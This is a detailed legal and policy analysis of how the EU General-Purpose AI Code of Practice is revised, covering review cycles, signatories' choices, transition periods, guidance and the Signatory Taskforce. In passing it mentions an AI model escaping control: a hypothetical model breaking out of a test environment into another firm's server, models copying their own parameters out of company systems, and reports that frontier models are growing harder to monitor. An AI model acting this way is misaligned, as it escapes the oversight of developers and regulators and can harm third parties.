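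The main procedure for revising the Code was a regular review every two years, which could lead to a "comprehensive overhaul". The AI Office would organise the review, possibly through a streamlined process, and then assess whether the new Code was adequate. Providers could then sign it. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance, and signatories would read the Code in light of it. The drafters thought guidance was better suited than a two-yearly review to keeping up with best practice and new standards.

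The drafters also wanted emergency updates, for use against "an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm" or to limit the effects of such harm. An update would be issued quickly, and the AI Office would check afterwards whether it had been necessary. The drafters admitted that they hadn't worked out the details and asked for suggestions, including on who should have the authority to enact these updates.

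The final Code has no such appendix, but the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter repeated most of the ideas in their own names in a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code, at least for their chapter and ideally for all three. They said regular reviews, for example every two years, would make changes more predictable for companies. They wrote that independent experts and other stakeholders should contribute, but that the consultation need not be as thorough as the one they had just spent nine months on. Emergency updates should be possible "only in very rare and exceptional cases" and could take effect immediately. They also said the AI Office should continually publish guidance on how to comply as circumstances changed.

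The Commission adopted the two-year cycle and applied it to the whole Code rather than one chapter. The chairs had asked it to publish a revision mechanism alongside the Code, but it didn't and still hasn't. It has not committed to a lighter consultation, saying only that it "may propose a streamlined process", a phrase that comes almost word for word from the March appendix.

The Commission has partly taken up the idea of guidance. In 2025 it said that the AI Office might issue guidance on concepts in the Code, and some explanatory material has followed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. A single report on one commitment, more than a year after the Code was published, is still some way from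 the continuous guidance that the chairs had in mind.

The Commission's published answers do not mention emergency updates. These would be hard to fit into a voluntary code, because the drafters accepted in their third draft that signatories would need to sign any update. A change could take effect immediately only for companies that had agreed in advance to accept such changes, and the Code has no clause providing for this. The Commission also has less need of emergency updates now that it can require safety measures or order a model off the market. But those powers apply to individual providers, so the Commission might have to use them several times to address a danger shared by several companies' models.

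The chairs also proposed a foresight unit, because they worried that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" and about what this meant for the AI Office's work. Without such scanning, the AI Office would have trouble telling when the Code needed an update. The stocktaking of November 2026 shows that somebody in the AI Office now does at least some of it.

### The steps of a formal update

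The law requires few of the steps that the AI Office took to draft the code in 2024 and 2025. The table compares the likely sequence for an update with that of the first drafting.

| Step | Who acts | Required by law? | In 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to open a review | AI Office | No fixed trigger; the AI Office acts "as appropriate" | The Act itself set a deadline for the first code |
| Choose drafters and invite participants | AI Office | No; it "may" invite providers and national authorities | Thirteen independent experts and more than 1,400 participants |
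| Write and consult on drafts | Drafters and participants | No set number of drafts or consultations | Three drafts and a final text, over 1,600 written submissions, 40 workshops |
| Give an opinion on adequacy | AI Board | Yes, since July 2026 | The Board made its own assessment |
| Assess adequacy and publish the result | Commission | Yes | 22 days after publication of the Code |
| Invite providers to sign | AI Office | No, but the Commission has promised to invite signatories | Began before the adequacy finding |
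| Sign | Each provider | No | Providers could sign at any time |

Article 56 places some limits on what a new text can contain. The AI Office and the Board must aim to ensure that a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, states its objectives clearly and takes "due account" of the interests of everyone concerned, including the people AI affects. It would be difficult to take account of those interests without consulting anyone, but one short consultation might be enough. The AI Office could introduce a streamlined process without changing the law.

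The Act requires the Commission to assess codes of practice but doesn't mention amended versions, so it is unclear whether a small change needs a new assessment. The only sensible reading is that a substantially new text does, because signatories would otherwise not know whether they could rely on it. The Commission might decide that its earlier assessment still covers a minor correction, such as a clearer deadline, but a cautious company would want that decision in writing.

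The order of the last steps is flexible. In July 2025 the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, the day it published its opinion. In June 2026 it also invited signatures to the separate code on labelling AI-generated content before the adequacy assessment was complete, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Inviting signatures early saves time, but companies have to commit before they know whether the text will give them any legal benefit. For an update they might well prefer to wait, since they could rely on the old text in the meantime if the Commission hadn't withdrawn its adequacy finding.

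Board members can comment before the formal assessment. The AI Office discussed its plans for the third draft with them in 2025, according to European Commission minutes. In March 2026 the drafters of the labelling code presented their second draft to the Board in person, according to the Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). These early discussions are customary, not required, but they make a late objection from national governments less likely.

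### How long it would take

The first drafting took eleven months, according to *From Code to Compliance* by the European think tank interface. An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. Three drafts followed in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The first draft drew 354 responses and the second 336. With the opening consultation, these account for 1,117 of the roughly 1,600 submissions, and most of the rest presumably came in response to the third draft.

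An update should be quicker because the drafters would start from a text that companies already use. The later stages of earlier drafting processes are probably a better guide to its length than the whole year. The Code took about five months to go from its third draft to the Commission's opinion. The labelling code took less than four months to go from its second draft, in March 2026, to a positive finding on 8 July. A revision limited to a few measures might therefore take four to six months, if the AI Office already knew what it wanted to change. A full overhaul could take close to a year again, particularly if companies and civil society reopened old disputes over copyright or the list of systemic risks.

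A shortage of staff could slow either version. In 2025 the chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and they described its staff as constantly working to urgent deadlines. Since then the AI Office has also taken on enforcement. The Digital Omnibus requires that the office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on annual EU budget negotiations.

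To finish a thorough revision of the Code by summer 2027, the AI Office would have needed to start in summer 2026. It could still finish a narrow revision by then if it began by about March 2027. If it waits until July 2027 to open its review and repeats the 2024–25 procedure, signatories would receive the new text in mid-2028 at the earliest, three years after the first.

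## What a revised Code means for providers who signed the old one

A revised Code would bind only the providers that signed it. The European Commission told companies in 2025 that it would share any new text with signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. It also said that a signatory may withdraw its signature "at any time", and did not mention a notice period or a requirement to give reasons.

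A company that filled in the signature form committed to the Code as published on 10 July 2025 and agreed to nothing about later versions. If it ignored an invitation to sign a new text, its existing commitments would presumably stand and it would take on no new ones. The Commission hasn't said how it would interpret silence, but it would be hard to treat a signature on one text as consent to another.

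Providers' legal duties come from the AI Act. The European Commission maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. A provider that rejects a new measure must therefore still comply with Articles 53 and 55, but how it can prove compliance changes.

### No way to extend a code to everyone

Until July 2026 the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU, which might have extended it beyond its signatories. The AI Act never explained what "general validity" meant. On the strongest reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, so a provider that had refused to sign would have had to follow it anyway. A weaker reading comes from data protection law, where companies still choose whether to adhere to a code with general validity. The Commission never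 used the power, so no court had to choose between the two readings.

The Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity", on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. Whatever that term meant, no other provision could have extended an approved code to companies that hadn't signed it.

The Commission can still bind every provider, but only through rules outside the Code. Under Article 56(9), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it may adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate, though the date in that paragraph leaves some doubt about whether it still has this power. The Commission also said in its 2025 guidelines that it may adopt common specifications if it requests a harmonised standard and the standards bodies don't deliver a satisfactory one in time. It has not requested such a standard for general-purpose models. In both cases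 the Commission would be writing law, which providers could not avoid by declining to sign.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require an individual provider to take particular safety measures, which could be worded identically to measures in the revised Code. But it would have to justify the demand under the Act separately for each provider.

### Refusals and partial signatures

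Signing the Code is voluntary, and some companies have already refused. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. According to the law firm RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that go beyond the Act, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code overreach. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported on 30 July 2026 that Meta had still not signed.

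xAI made a more selective choice. It signed the Safety and Security chapter, which is by far the most demanding, and declined the Transparency and Copyright chapters. The European Commission accepted this and announced that xAI would have to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Twenty-six companies signed the full text in the summer of 2025, but the Commission's current list has 21. The Commission doesn't explain the difference. Some companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies that turned out not to provide general-purpose models. The Commission also lists only signatories that agree to publication, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company has left.

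The list therefore provides little evidence that companies withdraw. Meta and xAI are good evidence that companies can decline, but Meta risked little by staying outside the Code because the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. The consequences of refusing will become clearer as enforcement continues.

Meta and xAI also made their choices at the start, whereas a company that leaves later has to explain which of its earlier promises it no longer intends to keep. EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* draws a parallel with the social network X, which did leave a different EU code, the one on disinformation. The EU later made that code part of the system under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. X's departure shows that a large company will leave a voluntary EU code when it dislikes the terms, though that code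 covered a different subject under a different law.

### Whether the old text stays adequate

The Commission's answer covers the invitation and the right to withdraw. It leaves most of the practical questions about the older text open.

| Question | What the Commission has stated | What it has not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Does the 2025 text stay adequate? | It found that text adequate on 1 August 2025 | What happens to this finding when it approves a new text |
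| How long can a provider stay on it? | Signatories can withdraw at any time | Any date by which they must move to a new text |
| Can a provider accept one revised chapter and refuse another? | A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code for that subject | Whether it can combine chapters from different versions |
| Does a refusal bring more requests for information? | Providers that don't adhere to the Code may receive more | Whether this applies to a provider that still follows the old version |

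Everything that follows on these four questions is inference, some of it fairly safe.

No provision of the Act cancels the August 2025 adequacy finding when a new version of the Code is found adequate. Article 56 also refers to "codes" in the plural, so two adequate texts could exist side by side. The most natural conclusion is that the old finding stands until the Commission withdraws or replaces it, and that a signatory could keep relying on the 2025 text until then.

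How much that reliance would help a provider depends on why the AI Office revised the Code. If the new version only simplified the Model Documentation Form, the old form would cover Article 53 as well as before. If the Commission instead explained that the old text missed a kind of systemic risk that had since appeared, a provider could still point to the 2025 finding, but it could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem.

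If the Commission withdrew the old finding, providers might invoke the principle of legitimate expectations. EU courts sometimes protect a company that has relied on precise and unconditional assurances from an authority. This argument would be of limited help, because the Commission had announced regular reviews and noted in its 2025 opinion that the Code remained open to adaptation. A signatory could reasonably expect a warning and some time to adjust, but not to rely on the 2025 text indefinitely.

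The Commission could settle most of this with one sentence in its next adequacy assessment, setting a date when it will stop accepting the old Code. Without a date, each company's lawyers would have to guess, and some would advise signing a revised Code they disliked just to be safe.

### The first-year good-faith period

The best precedent for a transition to a revised Code is the first year of the duties, when the Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet implemented the whole Code. It gave the cybersecurity measures in the Safety and Security chapter as an example of what might take time.

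The European Commission made this promise in two versions. In its general questions and answers, it said the AI Office would not consider such signatories to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its answers for companies considering whether to sign, it said only that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments, and it made no promise about violations of the Act. A company deciding how fast to spend money on security would have wanted to know which version applied, so the transition terms for a revised Code should have a single wording.

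The law still applied despite the promise, and the European Commission expected companies already training or planning a model with systemic risk to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025.

The period seems to have worked roughly as announced. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. He writes that by the time the AI Office made its first formal requests later that month, it expected companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

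In 2025 the Commission gave up very little by being lenient, because it had no power to fine. If it offered a similar period of leniency for a revised Code in 2027, it would be choosing not to use powers it has. It has discretion over which cases to pursue, so it could tell signatories that it won't penalise them for introducing a new measure late. But it can't waive a duty in the Act, and it would be unwise to promise leniency for delays that contribute to a serious incident.

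The next transition could also be shorter, because signatories would already have a Safety and Security Framework, a reporting line to the AI Office and staff who know the Code. A few months might be enough for a single added measure. In the recent Digital Omnibus, for example, the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market four extra months to start marking AI-generated content. New security measures that require rebuilding data centres or replacing hardware would need longer.

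Two smaller concessions from 2025 could be more useful than a fixed date. The Commission did not require providers of older models to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" material, where this was impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Providers had to disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary. A revised Code could treat past testing the same way, since a company can't go back and monitor tests it ran two years earlier. The Commission also said it would take into account that external evaluators of models were still developing their methods. It could do the same for any new measure that depends on immature techniques.

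The leniency was mainly for companies that had signed and were running late. Companies that refused to sign got less, although the guidelines offered support to any provider that contacted the AI Office about its difficulties, and "particular consideration" to those releasing their first model with systemic risk. If the Commission followed the same pattern, signing the revised text would give a company time that it might not get by staying on the old text.

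### Accepting one chapter and refusing another

Article 56(7) of the Act expressly allows providers whose models pose no systemic risk to limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, which in practice means signing only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. The Act has no rule about signing only the chapter on systemic risk, as xAI did. The Commission accepted xAI's signature, which suggests that it regards the three chapters as separable for every provider. Nobody has much reason to challenge this practice in court, because it benefits providers and the Commission chose it.

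A provider could probably sign a revised Safety and Security chapter and refuse a revised Copyright chapter. It is less clear whether the provider would then remain a signatory of the old Copyright chapter or whether the Commission would treat it as having opted out. Remaining a signatory makes more sense. The chapters have different authors and cover different duties, so a new safety chapter would not make the old copyright measures less suitable.

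Mixing versions within a chapter would be much harder, because the steps of the Safety and Security chapter depend on one another. A signatory that adopted the new testing rules but kept the old criteria for acceptable risk might end up with a procedure that nobody had assessed. The Commission has accepted opt-outs from whole chapters, but it has never said that a company can sign a chapter and leave out a measure.

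A provider that has no model with systemic risk and plans none may still sign the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily. The Commission expects such a provider to specify which of its models the chapter will cover, so it can choose model by model. The Commission does not offer this option to developers of the most advanced models.

### Whether a refusal brings more requests

The Commission asks more of providers outside the Code because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. That reason applies only partly to a provider that stays on the 2025 text. The AI Office would still receive the provider's framework and Model Reports and would understand most of what it does. It would know less about how the provider addresses whatever the revision added, and its extra questions would probably focus on that.

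The first round of enforcement gives some evidence of how the AI Office chooses which providers to question. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security against theft, access for external evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. She did not mention signing the Code as a criterion.

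The Commission separately sent more than 30 companies requests about copyright. According to Virkkunen, it chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only 21 companies are listed as signatories of the Copyright chapter, so at least ten recipients were not on that list. But a signatory that had failed to publish the summary or answer the questions would presumably have received a request too. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies had received requests by 1 September, and Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

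Signing does not exempt a provider from scrutiny either. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, although both are full signatories. According to Uuk, it also asked them about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A provider that refused to sign a revised Code would probably face some additional questions, but it would face more if it had an incident or routinely ignored informal letters. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is impossible to compare Meta's treatment with that of a similar company that signed.

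The AI Office's size also limits what it can ask of providers. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. If two or three large providers each stayed on a different version or chose their own methods, officials would have to assess each company's approach separately. With so few people, they might well focus only on the measures that matter most.

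### One provider, three choices

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work together. A company signs the full Code in July 2025 and releases a model with systemic risk in March 2026. In November 2027 the AI Office publishes a revised Safety and Security chapter, which newly requires signatories to tell the Office within three days if a model breaks out of a test environment, even if they haven't released that model. The Commission finds the revised text adequate in December and says nothing about its 2025 finding. In March 2028 the company's next model breaks out during testing and gets into another firm's server.

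| | Signs the revised text | Stays on the 2025 text | Withdraws from the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Promises under the Code | The revised measures, including the three-day report | The measures of 2025 | None |
| What it can offer as proof | Adherence to the revised text | Adherence to the 2025 text, probably for as long as the old finding stands | Its own measures, with an explanation of why they are good enough |
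| What the AI Office can demand | Information, access for evaluations and safety measures | The same, probably with questions about the new measure | The same, plus a report on how the company complies, and possibly more requests |

The first row of the table matters most. Article 55 requires the company to report serious incidents without undue delay, whichever version of the Code it has signed. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. The released model of 2026 clearly falls under the duty. It is harder to say whether a model still in testing does, and a later section discusses that question.

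**If the company signs**, it has three days to report the break-out. Meeting that deadline is good evidence that it reported in time, though the Commission may still find its security inadequate. If it reports after a week, it has broken its commitment under the Code, but that is not automatically an infringement of the Act. To fine the company for the delay, the Commission would have to show that a week was "undue delay", which would be easier against a company that had itself agreed to three days. The company might get some leeway if it had signed only recently and was still setting up its reporting system. If it had implemented its commitments, the Commission could count this in its favour when setting a fine for something else.

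The company would also need to update its Safety and Security Framework. It would apply the new measure to any further tests of the 2026 model, but presumably wouldn't have to reconstruct every test from before the release.

If the company stays on the 2025 text, it has not promised to report the break-out within three days. Whether it must report at all depends on whether the break-out is a serious incident under Article 55. If it is, the company must report it "without undue delay", and officials could use the revised Code as a guide to what that means, so refusing the new measure would have gained the company very little. If it is not, the company can legally stay silent, and the AI Office would have to find out through a whistleblower, the other firm or a request for information.

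The Commission's description of the Code would make the refusal harder to defend. If the Code creates no new obligations, the three-day report must be a way to meet an existing duty, and a company that refuses to file it needs another way to meet that duty. The company could reply, as Meta did in 2025, that the measure goes beyond the Act. If it were right, it could ignore the measure and still comply with the Act. The dispute would reach the EU courts only if the Commission took a formal decision against the company.

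In the meantime, the AI Office could ask the company how it handles incidents during testing. The company should have an answer ready, preferably a short comparison of its own procedure with the new measure. The Commission currently suggests such a gap analysis to providers outside the Code, but it would be just as useful for a signatory of an older version. If the Commission later withdrew its 2025 finding, the company would need to extend the comparison to the rest of the text.

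**If a provider withdraws**, it can no longer use any part of the Code to demonstrate compliance, including the many measures it did not object to. *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires the provider to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, signatories submit their frameworks and Model Reports through a secure platform called EU SEND, and non-signatories use the same platform to report how they intend to comply. Both groups also use it to report incidents.

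The company could keep following the 2025 measures and describe them as its alternative means. This might not change its engineering work, but its lawyers would have much more to write. The gap analysis would probably use the revised Code as its benchmark, because that would be the latest text the Commission had found adequate. The company would then still have to explain what it does instead of the three-day report. It would presumably also lose its place in the Signatory Taskforce, where it could have argued for a narrower reading of the measure.

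If a company withdrew from the Code, the AI Office could still ask it for information, including about the years when it was a signatory, and the company would have to answer. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer a request can receive a second one, and faces a fine if it doesn't answer that one either. The company could apparently rejoin the Code whenever it wanted, because the Commission has set no deadline for signing.

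## How duties can change while the text stays the same

A signatory that stays on the 2025 text still has to adjust as its duties change. Several commitments in the Safety and Security chapter refer to the state of the art, which advances with research. The AI Office can publish guidance on how to read the chapter, and the Commission can change which models the systemic-risk duties cover.

### Commitments tied to the state of the art

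The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best "at any given point in time". It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". A university or government institute can therefore raise the state of the art with a new testing method before any company adopts it.

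The higher standard applies mostly to how companies assess risk. Other commitments use looser wording or fixed numbers.

| Wording | Examples | What changes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| "State-of-the-art", usually with "at least" | The Safety and Security Framework, model evaluations, methods for modelling and estimating risk | Advances in research and technology |
| "Appropriate" | Safeguards, monitoring after release, risk scenarios | The risk from the model, and often the state of the art too |
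| A fixed number | Deadlines for incident reports, periods for keeping records | Only a formal update |

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. This definition alone would let a company test its models with the latest methods and protect them with older ones. But in the chapter's first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them "to adopt at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. This exception helps providers of weaker models, but few companies could conclusively rule out the risk from a frontier model.

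*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, noted that the final Code had less detail on risk frameworks than earlier versions and relied more on general principles. It suggested that the Commission might be hoping for companies to reach a consensus on what frameworks should contain. Such a consensus would largely determine what counts as best practice, because the glossary defines best practice by what providers accept. It would have less influence on the state of the art, because an agreement among companies can't hold back outside research.

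Signatories must keep a record of why they chose a particular method and show it to the AI Office on request. The chapter doesn't address techniques that one laboratory keeps secret, but a supervisor could hardly expect other laboratories to use them.

### Updating the Framework

Companies have to translate these standards into their own rules, mainly in the Safety and Security Framework. Measure 1.1 lists its contents. Besides the risk tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts, the company describes:

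- the trigger points at which it will run quick additional tests during a model's life;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed with a model, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk;
- how it will update the Framework itself.

Under Measure 1.2, the company carries out these plans. It runs the quick tests throughout development and after release, for example at set intervals or after a certain amount of training. It does a full risk assessment before release and repeats it if its reasons for considering the risk acceptable are no longer valid.

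Measure 1.3 requires Signatories to keep their Framework "at least state-of-the-art" and to reassess it every 12 months after placing a model on the market. They must reassess it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it, or will. The measure's examples include new model capabilities, safeguards that have become less effective, and serious incidents or near misses involving "their models or similar models". A serious incident at one company can therefore oblige its competitors to reassess their own Frameworks, if the incident suggests that the competitors' models also pose unacceptable risks.

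The reassessment covers the quality of the Framework and the company's record of following it. The company must consider how it develops and uses its models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. A signatory that released a model on 1 October 2025, for example, had to finish its first reassessment by 1 October 2026 and look ahead to October 2027. In July 2025, the drafters could not have described the models of that period, but the company still has to plan for them.

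Each new version of the Framework has a version number, a date and a changelog of how and why the company changed it. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. This should help officials check what companies tell them. When the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed after their recent incidents, well-kept changelogs would already have contained much of the answer.

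Model Reports change even more often. For its most capable models, a signatory normally sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It must also update a report if its justification for accepting the risk has materially weakened. The Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one of the grounds, so a company may have to reassess a model it hasn't changed because a new evaluation technique has appeared.

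### A test that was good enough in 2025

The rule for less risky models can require more a year later under the same wording, because one of its conditions depends on the state of the art in benchmarks. A signatory may skip some steps, including independent external testing, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it already considers safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on "at least state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks" that measure both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk.

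Suppose that in July 2025 a company used the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark as one of its measures of general ability. Scores were then low enough that a stronger model could score much higher, but by September 2026 the best model solved nearly all of a revised version. A reference model at 96% and a new model at 97% would look almost equal on this test, even if the new one were far more capable. The company could no longer rely on this benchmark to claim the exemption and would need a harder one, even though the text of the Code had not changed.

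Tests of dangerous abilities, and the methods for running them, can become outdated in the same way. Signatories must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, so their testers have to keep up as those people get better tools.

Duties can also shrink. Signatories need not apply the chapter's cybersecurity commitment to a model that is less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can download. The commitment exists largely to prevent theft, and there is little reason to steal a model if a better one is free to download. The commitment may therefore cover a model in 2025 but stop applying later because another company has released a more capable open model. The provider would still have to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement, which has no such exemption.

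### Reading the chapter by its purpose

General wording cannot anticipate everything, so in the chapter's recital on interpretation, signatories accept that they should read all commitments and measures in light of the objective of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Lawyers call this purposive interpretation. The recital adds that this is particularly important for keeping the chapter effective and relevant "given the rapid pace of AI development".

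For example, a company's Framework might set trigger points under Measure 1.2 that require extra tests only after a certain amount of additional training. If its engineers then made the model much more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer, without further training, no test would be due. But the measure calls for "appropriate" trigger points, and the purpose of testing is to notice when a model has become more dangerous. The company should therefore add a trigger for computing time, which the measure already mentions as an example.

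Under a special rule in the same recital, signatories should resolve in good faith any doubts about the appendix that lists systemic risks and their sources. They should consider how likely and severe the harm is and how the Act defines systemic risk. This makes it harder to dismiss a danger just because it doesn't quite fit a heading. The chapter also describes its list of risk sources as non-exhaustive, and its glossary treats any list introduced by "including" as a minimum.

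Purposive interpretation can change what a word such as "appropriate" requires, but it cannot change a number. For example, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and appealing to the chapter's purpose cannot shorten that to three. EU courts would probably also hesitate to uphold a fine based on a reading that the company could not have foreseen.

### What guidance adds

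Signatories also recognise that they should read the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". This clause sets no cut-off date, so a company that signed in August 2025 accepted in advance that guidance from 2026 or 2027 would affect how it reads the text. This is the closest the chapter comes to updating automatically. The chairs had wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continually.

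The phrase refers to guidance on the Act, so it may not cover guidance on the Code alone. This probably matters little, because the Code describes a way to comply with the Act, and explaining one tends to explain the other.

The clearest example is the European Commission's guidelines on key concepts, which the Commission describes as complementing the Code. They don't bind the EU courts, which have the final word on what the Act means. But they constrain the Commission to some extent, because EU courts expect an authority that has published its approach to give reasons before departing from it. The guidelines matter more to signatories than their legal status suggests, because a company will encounter the Commission's reading of a measure before a court's.

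The report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, is harder to classify. The European Commission lists its department for communications networks, content and technology, which includes the AI Office, as the corporate author. The catalogue entry lists no individual authors and doesn't call the report guidelines or an official position. It describes a "research question" about how to interpret the commitment on responsibility for systemic risk. To answer it, the report examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It also considers proportionality and practices in other safety-critical industries.

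This document reads more like a legal study than an instruction, and a signatory could disagree with it and still comply with the Code. But it includes implementation priorities for all three measures under Commitment 8 and a detailed checklist for the measure on defining responsibilities. Compliance departments like checklists, and an official reviewing a Framework may well consult this one, so a company that does something different should be ready to explain why.

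### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also discusses the text with companies in the Signatory Taskforce, set up on 30 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Office announced the taskforce on 2 February, with the aim of applying the Code coherently.

The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, and signatories can choose whether to join. Most had joined by the time of the announcement, according to Werner (2026), *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The rules require the Taskforce to meet at least once a year, and members can request more meetings. It is modelled on a similar taskforce for the EU's code on disinformation.

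The Taskforce cannot change the Code. Its members exchange views on how to apply the commitments, discuss new research and hear what the AI Office expects. They may also comment on guidance before publication, though this does not replace formal public consultation. As Werner explains, the AI Office has published the Taskforce's rules and membership in a document called the Vademecum. It has also promised to register meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

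The companies therefore have a regular opportunity to influence how officials interpret the text. Outsiders don't have the same access, although the Taskforce may gather their views. Providers that never signed the Code have no seat on the Taskforce either, even though they may later have to compare their measures with the Code as the AI Office interprets it.

The Taskforce has been more active than its rules require, holding its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, less than six months after it began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained how data on a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. The AI Office also went through Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, under which rightsholders must be able to find out which web crawlers a company uses and whether those crawlers obey robots.txt.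 Both topics concern existing measures. A third topic, competitors' unsafe models, came closer to changing the Code.

### When guidance becomes a revision in disguise

Some companies' frameworks have raised the question of marginal-risk clauses, which cover cases where a competitor has released a more capable and possibly unsafe model and the company considers changing its own safety approach in response. The usual argument for these clauses is that one more such model adds little to the existing danger. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports the AI Office's view that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

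The chapter has no exemption for exceptional circumstances. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory proceeds with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and nothing expressly forbids it from considering what competitors have released.

The AI Office's view is legitimate guidance if it limits how companies may write those criteria and they must still show that the resulting risk is acceptable. It would be a revision if it allowed a company to release a model whose risks the company had judged unacceptable, merely because a rival had done the same. The public summaries don't make clear which the AI Office meant. The Office should clarify this in writing, because the difference concerns the chapter's most important promise.

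This example also shows that a disguised revision can weaken the Code. Companies would have little reason to object to guidance that lightened their duties, and the people exposed to the risk would not be part of the discussion.

A useful check on new guidance is to imagine a company that read the text carefully when it signed and chose a defensible way to follow it. The text already allows for guidance based on better methods that now exist, or on circumstances that have made the company's choice inadequate. But if the guidance rules out that choice even though neither the risks nor the available methods have changed, officials are probably rewriting the measure.

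One obvious way for duties to change while the text stays the same is for the AI Office to start treating an optional example as a requirement. Measure 5.1 lists several possible safeguards, including giving vetted users access to a model before everyone else. The AI Office could reasonably conclude that this staged access is the only appropriate safeguard for one particularly dangerous model. But if it required staged access for every model, it would be creating a new duty.

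The measure on responsibilities sets a firmer limit. A signatory is presumed to fulfil it by following a list of arrangements, as appropriate for the risks from its models. One is to put an executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk management. If the checklist in the report on Commitment 8 had an additional item, such as monthly meetings of the board's risk committee, a company could treat it as good advice, but the AI Office couldn't withdraw the Code's presumption from a company for not holding these meetings.

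Formal updates and guidance give companies different rights. A formal update needs an adequacy assessment, with the Board's opinion, and companies can decline to sign it. Guidance needs no assessment, opinion or signature, so officials who expect resistance to an update will be tempted to use guidance instead. Companies can object to guidance in the Taskforce or withdraw from the Code, but they generally can't ask the EU courts to annul a document without binding legal effects. A court would therefore probably consider the guidance only if the Commission relied on it in a binding decision, such as a fine.

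### Changing who is covered

The Commission can also change a provider's duties by moving the thresholds that decide which rules apply. The three main thresholds differ in how easily the Commission can move them.

| Threshold | What it decides | Where it appears | How the Commission can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | Whether a model normally counts as general-purpose | Commission guidelines | By issuing new guidelines |
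| One third of the original training compute | Whether a company that adapts a model becomes a provider | Commission guidelines | By issuing new guidelines |
| 10^25 operations | Whether the law presumes that a model has the capabilities linked to systemic risk | Article 51 of the Act | By delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |

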